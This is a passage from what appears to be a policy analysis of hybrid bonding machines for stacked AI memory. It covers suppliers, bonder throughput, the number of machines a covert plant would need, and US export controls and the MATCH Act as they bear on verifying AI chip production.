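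- ASML's 2024 presentation to investors included both forms of hybrid bonding in its map of future chipmaking for logic, DRAM and flash memory.

ASML's main patent describes a die-to-wafer bonder in which each die would travel around a track on its own holder. The die would pass through stations for inspection, cleaning, plasma activation and measurement. At the last station, the machine would lift the wafer to meet the die, whereas a conventional bonder uses a moving head to pick up each die and place it on the wafer. Because the holders would move independently, the stations could spend less time idle. Another patent filing describes how the bonder could pass a map of the die positions to a lithography machine, which would then need to check only a few marks before printing on the bonded wafer.

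ASML has decades of experience with alignment and particle control, the two factors that Zhang and colleagues say determine bonding yield. But Zhang and colleagues also list several unsolved problems, including how the die first touches the wafer, how to adapt the other process steps to dies moving on a track, and how to keep the whole loop clean.

Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, disputes that ASML is becoming a rival. He describes the two companies as partners on placement accuracy and expects ASML to concentrate over the next ten years on stacking transistors within chips (Kitson, 2026, *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply thanks to strong demand*). Blickman has an interest in reassuring Besi's shareholders. Even so, companies patent many machines that they never sell, and the report of design work with suppliers concerns an early stage of development. ASML has probably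 worked seriously on bonding, but the evidence does not establish that a product is coming, or when.

ASML would be one of the easier entrants for a verifier to deal with. Almost any agreement that tracked chipmaking equipment would already require ASML to report its EUV machines, and it could report bonders through the same system.

### Whether a switch to hybrid bonding would narrow supply

Hybrid bonders currently have fewer suppliers than the thermocompression machines that stack today's HBM, which is a common argument for watching them. This may no longer be true by the time HBM switches to hybrid bonding.

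At least three companies supply thermocompression bonders for HBM. Hanmi's main customers are SK Hynix and Micron, and Hanwha has also supplied SK Hynix. ASMPT (2025) reported orders from several HBM makers, including a bulk order of machines for 12-die stacks that it had installed at the leading maker. Samsung reportedly buys machines from SEMES and Japan's Shinkawa, which would bring the total to five. Besi's TC Next had five customers across logic, memory and photonics by the end of 2025, but this doesn't show that any of them uses it to produce HBM in volume.

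Most of these companies are also developing hybrid bonders.

| Company | Home | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder, late 2026 | Thermocompression bonder for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi | Netherlands | In volume production for logic; orders for HBM development | TC Next has memory customers |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Shipped to customers; no confirmed volume production | In production |
| SEMES | South Korea | Reportedly qualified by Samsung | Reportedly in production |
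| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Under evaluation at SK Hynix | In production |
| Hanmi | South Korea | New prototype due by the end of 2026 | In production |
| ASML | Netherlands | Reported, but not announced | None known |

Only one company supplies hybrid bonders used in volume production, compared with three to five for HBM thermocompression bonders. Its machines stack logic, and no company's hybrid bonders are yet in volume production for HBM. If all four challengers that have already built machines succeeded, hybrid bonding would have five suppliers, or six if ASML also entered the market. Supply would then be no more concentrated than it is for thermocompression today, and four or five of the suppliers would be the same companies.

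Some of the challengers may fail. Hybrid bonding needs much cleaner machines than solder bonding, and a memory maker might approve only one or two suppliers for its first production lines. Besi could keep most of the market for several years, as its position with Samsung suggests. But memory makers already buy thermocompression bonders from several suppliers, and they have little reason to accept a single supplier for the machines that replace them. Zhang and colleagues think the Korean challengers are catching up, and they expect HBM to adopt die-to-wafer bonding no earlier than 2029, if at all. A delay would give the challengers more time to catch up.

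A count of qualified suppliers also understates how many companies a verifier would need to ask. Commercial customers reject a bonder that is too slow or spoils too many stacks, but a state making memory in secret might accept both faults, so an evaluation machine that failed qualification could still be useful to it. A register would have to include prototypes, evaluation machines and early generations, starting with the bonder that Hanwha delivered in 2022. These are easy to overlook because they may never appear in published order totals.

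The six companies in the table are based in three countries, and Applied's role in Kinex would add the United States. If those four governments cooperated, they could require almost complete records of die-to-wafer bonders made outside China. Chinese toolmakers are also developing bonders, and records that omitted them would have a serious gap.

One company's records would therefore cover nearly all the die-to-wafer machines in volume production today. A verifier should plan for about six suppliers, plus any in China, by the time HBM needs hybrid bonders. That is still manageable, but far more than the single supplier of EUV machines. A switch to hybrid bonding in HBM may well not make supply any more concentrated than it is for thermocompression bonders, so the best reason to start collecting records early is that the list of machines is short now.

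### Wafer-to-wafer bonders and their ordinary uses

The best-known makers of wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders are EV Group of Austria, Tokyo Electron of Japan and SUSS of Germany. EV Group is a private company that specialises in wafer bonding and related processes. Tokyo Electron is one of the world's largest chip equipment makers, and bonders are a small part of its business. SUSS is a smaller specialist that also markets a platform for both wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer bonding.

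None of the three appears to publish a running total of hybrid bonders as Besi does, so outsiders cannot confidently say how many exist or how the market is divided among the companies. Published market shares are a poor guide because they often combine hybrid bonding with other kinds of wafer bonding. A verifier would need the companies' own delivery records, going back at least ten years.

More suppliers may follow. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers at Inha University in South Korea, who concluded from a patent analysis that ASML is probably developing a wafer-to-wafer bonder based on TWINSCAN, its platform for lithography machines. This project is also unannounced. Lithography and wafer bonding both depend on aligning a whole wafer very precisely, so ASML already has much of the technology it would need.

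Most wafer-to-wafer bonders have no connection to AI. Sony brought hybrid bonding to phone cameras in 2016. In a stacked image sensor, one wafer carries the light-sensitive pixels and another carries the circuits that read them, which leaves more room for pixels. Wafer-to-wafer bonding requires the dies on both wafers to be the same size, which is easy to arrange in image sensors. Most designs have only two or three layers, so a bad die spoils far less good silicon than it would in a stack of 16.

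Makers of 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, use hybrid bonding to join a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits. Making the cells takes a lot of heat, which can damage the control transistors if both are on the same wafer. Using separate wafers avoids this problem and lets the manufacturer choose the best process for each. YMTC of China, Kioxia of Japan and Kioxia's American partner SanDisk all sell flash memory made this way.

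Zhang and colleagues expect DRAM makers to adopt wafer-to-wafer bonding after flash makers. If they use it for ordinary DRAM, bonders will appear in the same plants that produce the dies for HBM. An inspector could then no longer treat a bonder there as a sign of HBM production, because the owner might be using it to make memory for laptops or phones.

Chipmakers also use wafer bonders to join plain insulating surfaces without copper pads for several other products. The machine aligns the wafers and presses them together in much the same way, so its presence would not even prove that a plant does hybrid bonding.

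Shortening the list by leaving out older or less accurate machines would be risky for a verifier. Bonders for image sensors and flash memory align wafers well enough for pitches of a few micrometres, while today's HBM has a reported pitch of about 10 micrometres. An old image-sensor bonder could therefore probably align memory wafers accurately enough. The owner would still have to thin each wafer, control dust and accept the heavy losses that come from stacking untested dies.

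Wafer-to-wafer bonding thus has few established suppliers, but it is a poor chokepoint for AI chips. The machines have been on sale for so long, and have so many ordinary uses, that knowing where they are reveals little. A register should still include them, but inspectors would have to look at the wafers going into a machine to tell whether its use is suspicious.

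## How much stacked memory one bonder can make

A state that wanted to make AI chips in secret would need very few die-to-wafer bonders. Two to five machines could stack enough memory for 100,000 accelerators a year if every stack worked, and about 21 of the slower machines would be enough even if four in five stacks failed. These are estimates for a hypothetical factory, since no company yet makes HBM in volume with hybrid bonding. They depend mostly on how fast the machines work in practice, and the published figures for that are inconsistent.

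### Calculating a bonder's yearly output

The number of good stacks that one bonder can make in a year is

stacks per year = placements per hour × hours per year × share of time in use × yield ÷ bonds per stack

In each placement, the machine sets down one die and bonds it. A 16-high stack has 16 bonds, so it takes 16 placements. A year has 8,760 hours, and the share of time in use accounts for time lost to maintenance, product changes and waiting. Yield is the share of finished stacks that work.

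The formula assumes that memory makers will place dies one at a time. That seems likely for tall stacks, and TechSearch International (2025) reports that Micron favours this method for HBM.

### Conflicting figures for speed

Besi's product page for its hybrid bonder, *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC*, gives the highest speed for a current machine, "up to 2,000" chips an hour. This is an upper limit because it is for a dry cycle, in which the machine goes through its movements without the delays of real bonding. *NHanced Leads the Industry in Hybrid Bonding Production* (2025), an announcement by Besi's customer NHanced Semiconductors, repeats the figure and calls it about ten times faster, without saying faster than what. If NHanced meant its previous equipment, that equipment placed about 200 chips an hour.

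Tom's Hardware gives a speed of around 1,600 placements an hour for Kinex, the integrated system built around Besi's bonder. This figure could be for one bonder or for a whole system, which can hold up to six bonders according to the Applied Materials brief. It is probably for one bonder, because 1,600 is close to Besi's own rating. If it were for a system with six bonders, each would place only about 270 dies an hour.

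Zhang and colleagues give a much lower estimate. Their enquiries suggest that die-to-wafer bonding currently processes at most one wafer an hour, which would be roughly 500 placements for memory. Raaijmakers (2025), who attended a press meeting about the system, also described the throughput as "still poor" in *With Kinex, Applied and Besi provide a glimpse into their hybrid bonding*. ASMPT's AMICRA NANO, a hybrid bonder that places dies to within 200 nanometres, is slower still, at 200 to 400 components an hour according to Semiconductor Today.

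The gap between 2,000 and 500 probably reflects the usual difference between a machine's rated speed and its speed in a factory. The factory speed better predicts what a cheater could make, but a verifier can use the rating as a safe upper limit.

### Why accuracy costs speed

At 2,000 placements an hour, the machine has 1.8 seconds for each die. As Patel and colleagues described the process in 2024, an arm collects the die and flips it over, and a bond head picks it up by suction. The machine must then find the alignment marks, correct the position and lower the die onto the wafer. Fast-moving parts vibrate, and the machine has to wait for them to settle to place the die precisely. They also shed particles, which can ruin a bond.

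Greater accuracy makes Besi's machines slower. Its *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced*, a machine for coarser work, places up to 7,000 dies an hour to within 5 micrometres (µm). The hybrid bonder is 50 times as accurate but has less than a third of the rated speed. *Packaging Developments From ECTC 2022* (Patel, 2022) reported that a Besi bonder rated at 2,000 dies an hour fell below 1,000 when it had to be accurate to even 1 µm. Besi has since introduced more accurate machines, so that ratio of actual to rated speed may no longer hold.

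Running the machine faster can reduce the output of working stacks if it worsens alignment. Patel reports a TSMC test at a 3 µm pitch in which 98% of bonds worked when misalignment was under 0.5 µm, but only 60% when it was over 1 µm. At 98% per bond, about 72% of 16-high stacks would work, but at 60% only about one in 3,500 would.

Memory could need less precise bonding than logic, because a 10 µm pitch allows an error of about 2.5 µm and memory makers are exploring even wider spacing. The one-wafer estimate comes from uses that are mostly logic, so it may be too low for memory. But Patel puts the dies in a 16-high stack at around 30 µm thick, and such fragile dies may need slower handling. Nobody can say which effect is larger until a memory maker runs a production line.

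### Two worked cases

To turn one wafer an hour into placements, a verifier needs to know how many memory dies fit on a wafer. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3. A 16-gigabit die would therefore cover about 100 mm². A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

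where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. With d = 300 mm and A = 100 mm², this is 707 − 67, or about 640 dies. Newer dies are probably larger. A die 11 mm square, which is the package width that Patel gives for HBM3, would bring the number down to about 520. The slow case below uses 500, a round number that leaves a few places empty.

Both cases also rest on these assumptions:

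- Each stack has 16 memory dies, and each accelerator has eight stacks.
- The bonder is in use 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. This is a guess, not a reported figure.
- Every stack works.
- Prepared dies and wafers are always ready when the bonder needs them.

In the fast case, the bonder makes 1,600 placements an hour:

1,600 × 8,760 × 0.7 ÷ 16 ≈ 613,000 stacks a year

That is enough for about 77,000 accelerators. In the slow case, it makes 500 placements an hour:

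500 × 8,760 × 0.7 ÷ 16 ≈ 192,000 stacks a year

A slow bonder's output is enough for about 24,000 accelerators. Supplying 100,000 accelerators would take the full output of 1.3 fast bonders or 4.2 slow ones, so a manufacturer would have to buy two fast bonders or five slow ones.

The number of bonders needed depends as much on the number of stacks per accelerator as on bonding speed. Patel, Xie and Bennett list 1,024 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra. If each stack held 64 gigabytes, the chip would need 16, and the number of bonders would double. A cheater could also use fewer bonders by building accelerators with fewer stacks, though these accelerators would perform somewhat worse.

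### The same calculation with poor yield

A new plant working in secret would probably lose many stacks. In the earlier estimate, dust left only about 20% of 16-high stacks working. For the slow case, the table uses this yield and also the 72% yield that follows from a 98% success rate per bond. It also includes a bonder that runs at the AMICRA NANO's lower speed.

| Placements per hour | Stacks that work | Good stacks per bonder per year | Accelerators per bonder per year | Bonders needed for 100,000 accelerators a year |
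|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 100% | 613,000 | 77,000 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 100% | 192,000 | 24,000 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 72% | 139,000 | 17,000 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 20% | 38,000 | 4,800 | 21 |
| 200 | 20% | 15,000 | 1,900 | 52 |

At the reported price of $4.3 million each, 21 bonders would cost about $90 million. Poor yield would make a secret plant less efficient but would not make the bonders unaffordable.

The 20% rows may also be too pessimistic, because they assume that the plant finishes every stack, even after a bad bond. A plant that detected each failure immediately could abandon the stack and skip the remaining placements. With a yield of 20% over 16 bonds, each bond succeeds about 90% of the time, so the plant would make an average of about 8 placements per stack instead of 16 and need about 11 slow bonders instead of 21. Besi's machine can check a die's position with infrared light without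 unloading the wafer, which would catch misplaced dies but not necessarily the voids that dust causes.

### Why other steps may limit output first

These figures are ceilings, because a bonder can only stack the dies that the rest of the factory supplies. In the fast case, one bonder would use about 9.8 million good dies a year, or about 1,600 wafers a month at 500 good dies per wafer. To supply 100,000 accelerators, the plant would need almost 26,000 memory wafers a year if every stack worked. It would need 128,000 if only 20% of stacks worked and it finished every stack, even the faulty ones.

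Each of those wafers needs through-silicon vias, the vertical wires through the dies. Patel, Xie and Bennett say the tools that make these vias are the main bottleneck when a manufacturer converts ordinary DRAM production to HBM. Producers state their HBM capacity as the number of wafers they can put through this process. A cheater would also need logic dies and final packaging, so a few spare bonders would not be enough to make a single accelerator.

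Measurement can also slow production. According to the Applied Materials brief, checking the alignment and feeding back a correction took one to two hours before Kinex. Kinex shortens this to about ten minutes. A plant without such a system might bond a whole wafer or two before staff learned that the machine had drifted.

The assumption of 70% use could be too high for a hidden plant, which could not easily call in the manufacturer's engineers. Memory makers rely heavily on these engineers. In 2025, Hanmi withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's factories after SK Hynix ordered thermocompression bonders from a competitor. Patel, Xie and Bennett judged that without service, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. Hybrid bonders are more delicate than thermocompression bonders. If a lack of service halved the time they were in use, the number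 of bonders in every row of the table would double.

A cheater might also avoid die-to-wafer bonders by placing the dies on a carrier wafer and bonding them all at once, which is called collective bonding. A wafer-to-wafer bonder presses the wafers together for about 20 minutes (Patel et al., 2024), so a machine with one bonding chamber could bond up to three wafers an hour, or 1,500 dies if each wafer holds 500. That is close to the fast case. The plant would still need another machine to put the dies on the carrier, and the alignment errors of the two steps add up (Pleschke and Dragoi, *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding*, 2026). Besi's coarser machine, with errors of up to 5 µm, would not be accurate enough for a 10 µm pitch.

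### What a small number of bonders means for monitoring

Each bonder can stack so much memory that a verifier has few machines to track. Customers had ordered just over 215 bonders from Besi by October 2026, and inspectors could plausibly visit every one. The 30 bonders at Besi's largest known logic installation could in principle stack memory for between 700,000 and 2.3 million accelerators a year, if the owner converted them all to memory production and had enough dies.

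The same arithmetic makes gaps in the record more serious. If a register missed four of those 215 machines, about 2%, those four could stack memory for about 96,000 accelerators a year in the slow case and 307,000 in the fast case, before yield losses. A register of bonders would therefore have to be almost perfect, whereas a register of individual chips could miss 2% and still account for nearly all the world's computing power.

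A single bonder could make enough memory for a smaller violation. Memory for 10,000 accelerators takes 1.28 million placements, which one slow bonder could make in about five months, again assuming that every stack worked. Memory for 1,000 accelerators would take it about 15 days, or 11 weeks at a yield of 20%. Even a research machine that places 200 dies an hour could make the memory for 10,000 accelerators in little more than a year. A verifier worried about violations of this size would have to track bonders in universities and development laboratories as well as in factories.

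The number of machines needed may also fall. Besi's 50-nanometre prototype has a higher target speed than earlier generations, according to Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Quartr's *BE Semiconductor Industries (BESI) Investor presentation summary* (2026) reports a longer-term goal of more than 5,000 placements an hour with an accuracy of 25 nanometres. At that speed, one bonder could stack memory for about 240,000 accelerators a year under the assumptions of the worked cases. This is still only a target, but it is a reason for a register to record each machine's model and speed, since a count of machines alone would become a poorer guide to how much memory they could make if machines get faster.

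## China's own hybrid bonding and the export rules for bonders

A verifier needs to know which hybrid bonders China has and which it can build, because a handful may be enough to stack memory for 100,000 accelerators a year. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to mass-produce flash memory, and NAURA, another Chinese company, has orders for its own die-to-wafer bonder. The US export controls of December 2024 do not list hybrid bonders, but a bill before Congress could restrict many sales of them to China.

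### Chinese memory makers

YMTC can already polish, clean and align whole wafers reliably enough to make flash memory in volume. HBM would be harder, because a 16-high stack needs 16 good bonds, whereas YMTC's flash design needs only one. YMTC would also have to stack untested dies or learn die-to-wafer bonding.

YMTC's subsidiary XMC was developing HBM in late 2024, according to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of US chip controls by the research firm Rhodium Group. XMC could draw on YMTC's experience and try to make HBM by bonding whole wafers, though this is only an inference from the link between the two companies.

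CXMT is further ahead in HBM, but it does not need hybrid bonding yet. South Korean firms used solder for both the generation CXMT makes now and the one it is reportedly developing. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then have trouble expanding production and developing more advanced generations. A register of hybrid bonders would therefore reveal little about China's HBM output today, but it would become more useful if CXMT moved to a generation that needed the machines.

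### Huawei and the stacking of older chips

US controls give China another reason to invest in hybrid bonding. They limit its access to the tools that make the smallest transistors, so its companies are looking for other ways to improve their chips. Analysts cited in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) consider denser stacking one of the few ways left to narrow the performance gap. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, calls this approach its "Tau scaling law".

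Huawei also needs memory. It has relied mainly on HBM stockpiled from Samsung, and in September 2025 it announced plans for "proprietary" HBM. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT might make most of it, or Huawei might do so with partners.

Hybrid bonding could also let a designer place DRAM directly on top of a logic die made with an older process. The dense, very short connections would reduce the time the processor spends waiting for memory, which could make up for some of the performance lost by using older transistors. It would not make the transistors more efficient, and heat from the processor would make it harder for the DRAM above to hold its data.

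Such a chip would be hard for a verifier to track. Its logic could come from an older fab, and inspectors who counted HBM stacks would miss it if its memory never passed through an HBM production line. If both dies were the same size, a plant could join them with a wafer-to-wafer bonder. YMTC already bonds memory wafers to logic wafers, although its memory is flash. This design is a possible source of AI accelerators but not yet an established one.

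### Bonders from Chinese toolmakers

Beijing-based NAURA, China's largest maker of chip equipment, has launched two hybrid bonders for 300-millimetre wafers, one wafer-to-wafer and one die-to-wafer. In September, 박 (2026) wrote in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, citing NAURA's half-year report, that only the die-to-wafer machine had reached customer use.

NAURA launched that machine, the Qomola HPD30, in March 2026. Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million*, which cites the same half-year report, says that the machine has passed a customer's tests and won "mass orders". It does not give the number of machines or say whether any customer uses them in volume production. NAURA is therefore roughly level with Besi's South Korean challengers, perhaps slightly ahead of some.

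On 15 October 2026, NAURA also agreed to pay 405 million yuan (about $60.5 million, or roughly the price of 14 Besi bonders) for a competitor, Beijing Nuohe Jianwei Equipment. The start-up's main product is a hybrid bonder meant for HBM and chiplets, among other products. NAURA says the start-up has repeat orders and is testing machines with leading customers. But Nuohe Jianwei has not reached mass production, and it lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025.

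| Bonder | Type | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAURA Qomola HPD30 | Die-to-wafer | Passed customer tests and has orders; volume use not confirmed |
| NAURA's second bonder | Wafer-to-wafer | Launched; no customer reported |
| Nuohe Jianwei's bonder | Not specified | Under test with customers; some repeat orders |

None of these machines is confirmed to be used in volume production. YMTC's flash memory shows that China can use wafer-to-wafer bonding at scale, but not that Chinese companies can make the bonders.

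Chinese firms are also developing the tools that a bonding line needs besides the bonder. According to 박, Hwatsing has supplied advanced polishing machines to the HBM line of a major Chinese memory maker. In the first half of 2026, it also shipped its first new machine for thinning advanced memory wafers. AMEC, which makes etching tools, is working with major Chinese customers to test a machine that uses plasma to cut wafers into dies. AMEC aims to cover at least 70% of the types of equipment used in advanced packaging within five years, partly by buying other companies.

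A verifier should expect more Chinese suppliers than these. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of a Chinese equipment industry association, says that dozens of domestic firms are developing and producing key tools for every step of chipmaking. According to the article, mergers are expected, which would leave inspectors with fewer companies to ask. But the machines already sold by the absorbed companies would still exist, and their records might be harder to find.

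### What the US rules cover

AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that the American export controls of December 2024 did not target hybrid bonding equipment. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set them out in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The text of the rule supports the report, since it lists many chipmaking machines whose sale to China is restricted but no entry names a hybrid bonder or a wafer bonder.

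The omission is striking because the rule covers other parts of memory stacking. It restricts advanced HBM and some machines that etch through-silicon vias. One entry covers machines that etch more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, do so evenly across the wafer, and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. It also restricts software for designing packages that contain several dies.

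The closest entry for a bonder is in 3B991, a much less restricted category. It includes die bonders that place dies to within 10 micrometres, if they are specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits". This is an older term for circuits assembled from separate components and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. The next line covers machines that make many bonds in one operation, which describes a hybrid bonder quite well, although its examples are older kinds of machine. Even if 3B991 does cover hybrid bonders, it carries only anti-terrorism controls. These apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea and do not by themselves require a licence for exports to China.

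A sale can still need a licence because of who is buying. American companies need one to supply any foreign organisation on the US Entity List. The US added NAURA and XMC to the list in December 2024, but not CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns much of its revenue in China.

XMC is also one of 16 organisations under a stricter provision called footnote 5, which extends American controls to equipment made abroad. The provision covers most of category 3B991, but its licence requirements vary with where the seller is based. If hybrid bonders fall in that category, ASMPT, which is Singaporean, would need an American licence to ship one to XMC from Singapore, while Besi, which is Dutch, would not need one under this provision.

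In November 2025, during trade talks with China, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms. The suspension was for one year, during which a listed company could continue to obtain equipment through an unlisted subsidiary.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, is a bill to bring allied countries' export controls into line with American ones. If allies did not adopt matching controls by a deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment.

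The bill's original text names several types of machine that the controls must cover, including all tools for etching and filling through-silicon vias, but it does not name hybrid bonders. The controls would also cover other equipment if US agencies found that no "country of concern", a group that includes China, made it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the world's leading product. Besi makes the leading die-to-wafer bonder. NAURA has orders, but there is no evidence that it makes bonders in high volume or that they match Besi's, so the agencies could probably justify including bonders, though the bill would not require them to reach that conclusion.

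Another clause might cover bonders anyway. It covers all chipmaking equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". Those countries include Iran and North Korea, so read literally, the clause would cover machines that need a licence for Iran but not for China. The drafters probably did not intend this, since it would make their list of named machines almost pointless.

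The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) followed on 20 April. It drops the list of named machines and refers mainly to categories that are already controlled. Some tools for through-silicon vias would remain covered because they belong to those categories. The ambiguous clause remains but now applies only to equipment for which officials would normally refuse a licence.

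| | Original bill | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|
| Names tools for through-silicon vias | Yes | No |
| Names hybrid bonders | No | No |
| Date for judging Chinese competition | The day the bill becomes law | No fixed date; agencies review the list each year |
| Deadline for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |

The change in the third row could matter for bonders, because under the substitute they might leave the list once NAURA made comparable machines in volume. Later progress by NAURA would not affect the test in the original bill.

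Both versions also restrict sales to certain Chinese facilities, which is the most likely way for the bill to affect bonders. Allied countries would have to control the supply of almost any equipment to these facilities, whether or not the bill named the machine, or the United States would impose the restriction itself. The original bill covers plants that make advanced chips, all plants connected to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong, and all Chinese makers of chip equipment. Besi could not supply bonders to YMTC or CXMT, and NAURA would lose access to many foreign components.

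The narrower substitute no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only if US controls on buyers or uses already restricted them on 1 January 2026. CXMT's plants might still qualify as makers of advanced chips. An independent packaging contractor could fall outside both versions, depending on whether regulators counted packaging as part of making an advanced chip. This would be a serious gap for bonders, because packaging contractors are natural users of them.

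### Dutch opposition and the defence bill

Congressional leaders have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Three export control measures aimed at China moved into the bill in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding the chip bills (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

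The plan then became less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad. He said Congress might postpone it until 2027 if members could not amend it in time. The act was not yet law on that date.

It is also unclear which version Congress would pass. In *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 葉 (2026) wrote in December that allies would have 150 days to comply. That is the deadline in the original House bill, so the version for the defence bill may not follow the April substitute.

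The Dutch government is trying to have the measure removed from the defence bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The dispute is mainly about ASML, which makes about a fifth of its sales in China, but the outcome would also affect Besi. A verifier would need the Dutch government's help to obtain Besi's delivery records, and a dispute over who controls Dutch exports might make that help harder to get.

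### What uncontrolled sales mean for a register

Export controls create records because a seller applying for a licence must tell a government what the machine is, who will receive it and how the recipient plans to use it. If a bonder needs no licence, that record may not exist, and a verifier would have to rely on sellers' delivery lists, customs entries that may group bonders with other assembly machines, and buyers' own declarations.

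A ban would not produce a useful list of machines either, because refused applications would cover machines that were never delivered. A verifier would learn most from a system that allowed sales on condition that companies reported them. The December 2024 rule contains a possible model. According to Rhodium Group, an exception in the rule lets companies sell equipment to Chinese plants that make less advanced chips, subject to strict reporting. A seller that learns a plant is using the equipment for advanced chips must notify the US government within one business day. Governments could apply similar terms to bonders.

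Even good sales records show only where a machine was supposed to go. Rhodium Group notes that foreign companies have difficulty inspecting Chinese plants, so they may not know if a buyer moves a bonder. New licences would also give no information about bonders already in China. China would have to declare those, along with every bonder its own toolmakers had sold at home, since domestic sales would never have crossed a border.

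### The argument over controlling bonders

AI Frontiers argues that the United States should consider restricting the companies that make hybrid bonding systems. It would also restrict tools that measure the alignment of stacked dies and tools that cut wafers with plasma. It argues that controls should reflect what China can mass-produce itself.

There is a good case for acting early. In the month's notice before the December 2024 controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies bought about 7 million stacks from Samsung. Bonders would be even easier to stockpile because a buyer needs so few. At its recent rate, Besi receives orders for about 35 bonders in 150 days and 57 in 240 days, the two deadlines in the versions of the MATCH Act. Some bonders ordered after the bill passed would arrive after the deadline, but a long notice period could still defeat much of the purpose of a control.

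The main objection to the controls is that they encourage China to make its own equipment. Rhodium Group wrote in 2024 that US controls had accelerated China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers. Sales at the country's five largest listed makers of wafer-processing equipment had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters. The industry insiders Yicai Global interviewed in November 2026 also said that the restrictions had sped up the industry's growth. The controls plausibly had this effect, but this evidence does not separate it from the effects of state funding and a rapid expansion of Chinese chip production.

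The objection is somewhat weaker for bonders because Chinese substitutes are already on the way. NAURA launched its machines while the US equipment lists did not name foreign bonders, although fear of future controls may have encouraged it. A ban would still help NAURA by giving it customers who might otherwise buy from Besi, and working with them would help it improve its machines. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent this by also cutting off components to Chinese toolmakers. Rhodium Group doubted that losing American suppliers would slow these companies much, since they had spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on the United States.

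An export ban would also make verification harder, however quickly Chinese toolmakers improve. When Besi or ASMPT sells a bonder to a Chinese plant, the seller has a record outside China that inspectors can compare with what China declares. If the plant buys from NAURA instead, the seller's records are in China too. A ban might delay hybrid-bonded HBM in China by some years, but inspectors would have more trouble counting the bonders that China eventually used.

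## When memory makers are likely to switch

Memory makers will probably not use hybrid bonding to produce HBM in volume before 2029, and they may wait longer. HBM4 went into mass production with solder bumps, although many in the industry had expected it to be the first generation to use hybrid bonding. The main reason is that JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the height limit for HBM stacks, which left enough room for the bumps. Until memory makers switch, a register of die-to-wafer bonders would mostly list machines that stack logic.

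### Logic products already in production

TSMC first used SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), its hybrid bonding process, in volume production for AMD's stacked-cache processors and MI300 accelerators. TSMC reduced SoIC's pitch from 9 µm in 2023 to 6 µm in 2025 and plans to reach 4.5 µm by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026, Intel began shipping Clearwater Forest, a server processor with chiplets hybrid-bonded to base dies at a 9 µm pitch. Intel is aiming for 3 µm in the second generation of its process.

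The MI300 matters most to a verifier because it is an AI accelerator. TSMC bonds the chip's logic dies into a block, then mounts it beside the HBM in a CoWoS package. Some AI chips therefore already depend on hybrid bonders, though not for their memory. Nvidia and Amazon Web Services reportedly plan to use SoIC too (TrendForce, *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks*, 2026). If they do, many leading AI chips could need hybrid bonding for their logic before any HBM does.

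The switch to hybrid bonding was slow even in logic. Besi (2026) said on its second-quarter results call that its main customer in Taiwan, evidently TSMC, took more than three years to get it running. Blickman, Besi's chief executive, said that the three memory makers face the same qualification process and that the main hurdles are cost and yield.

Logic makers also had more to gain. Semiconductor Engineering puts solder's limit at a pitch of about 10 µm, which is enough for HBM4 but not for the products above. And as long as soldered stacks meet the standard, a memory maker that uses a more expensive process will struggle to compete on price.

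### The height budget

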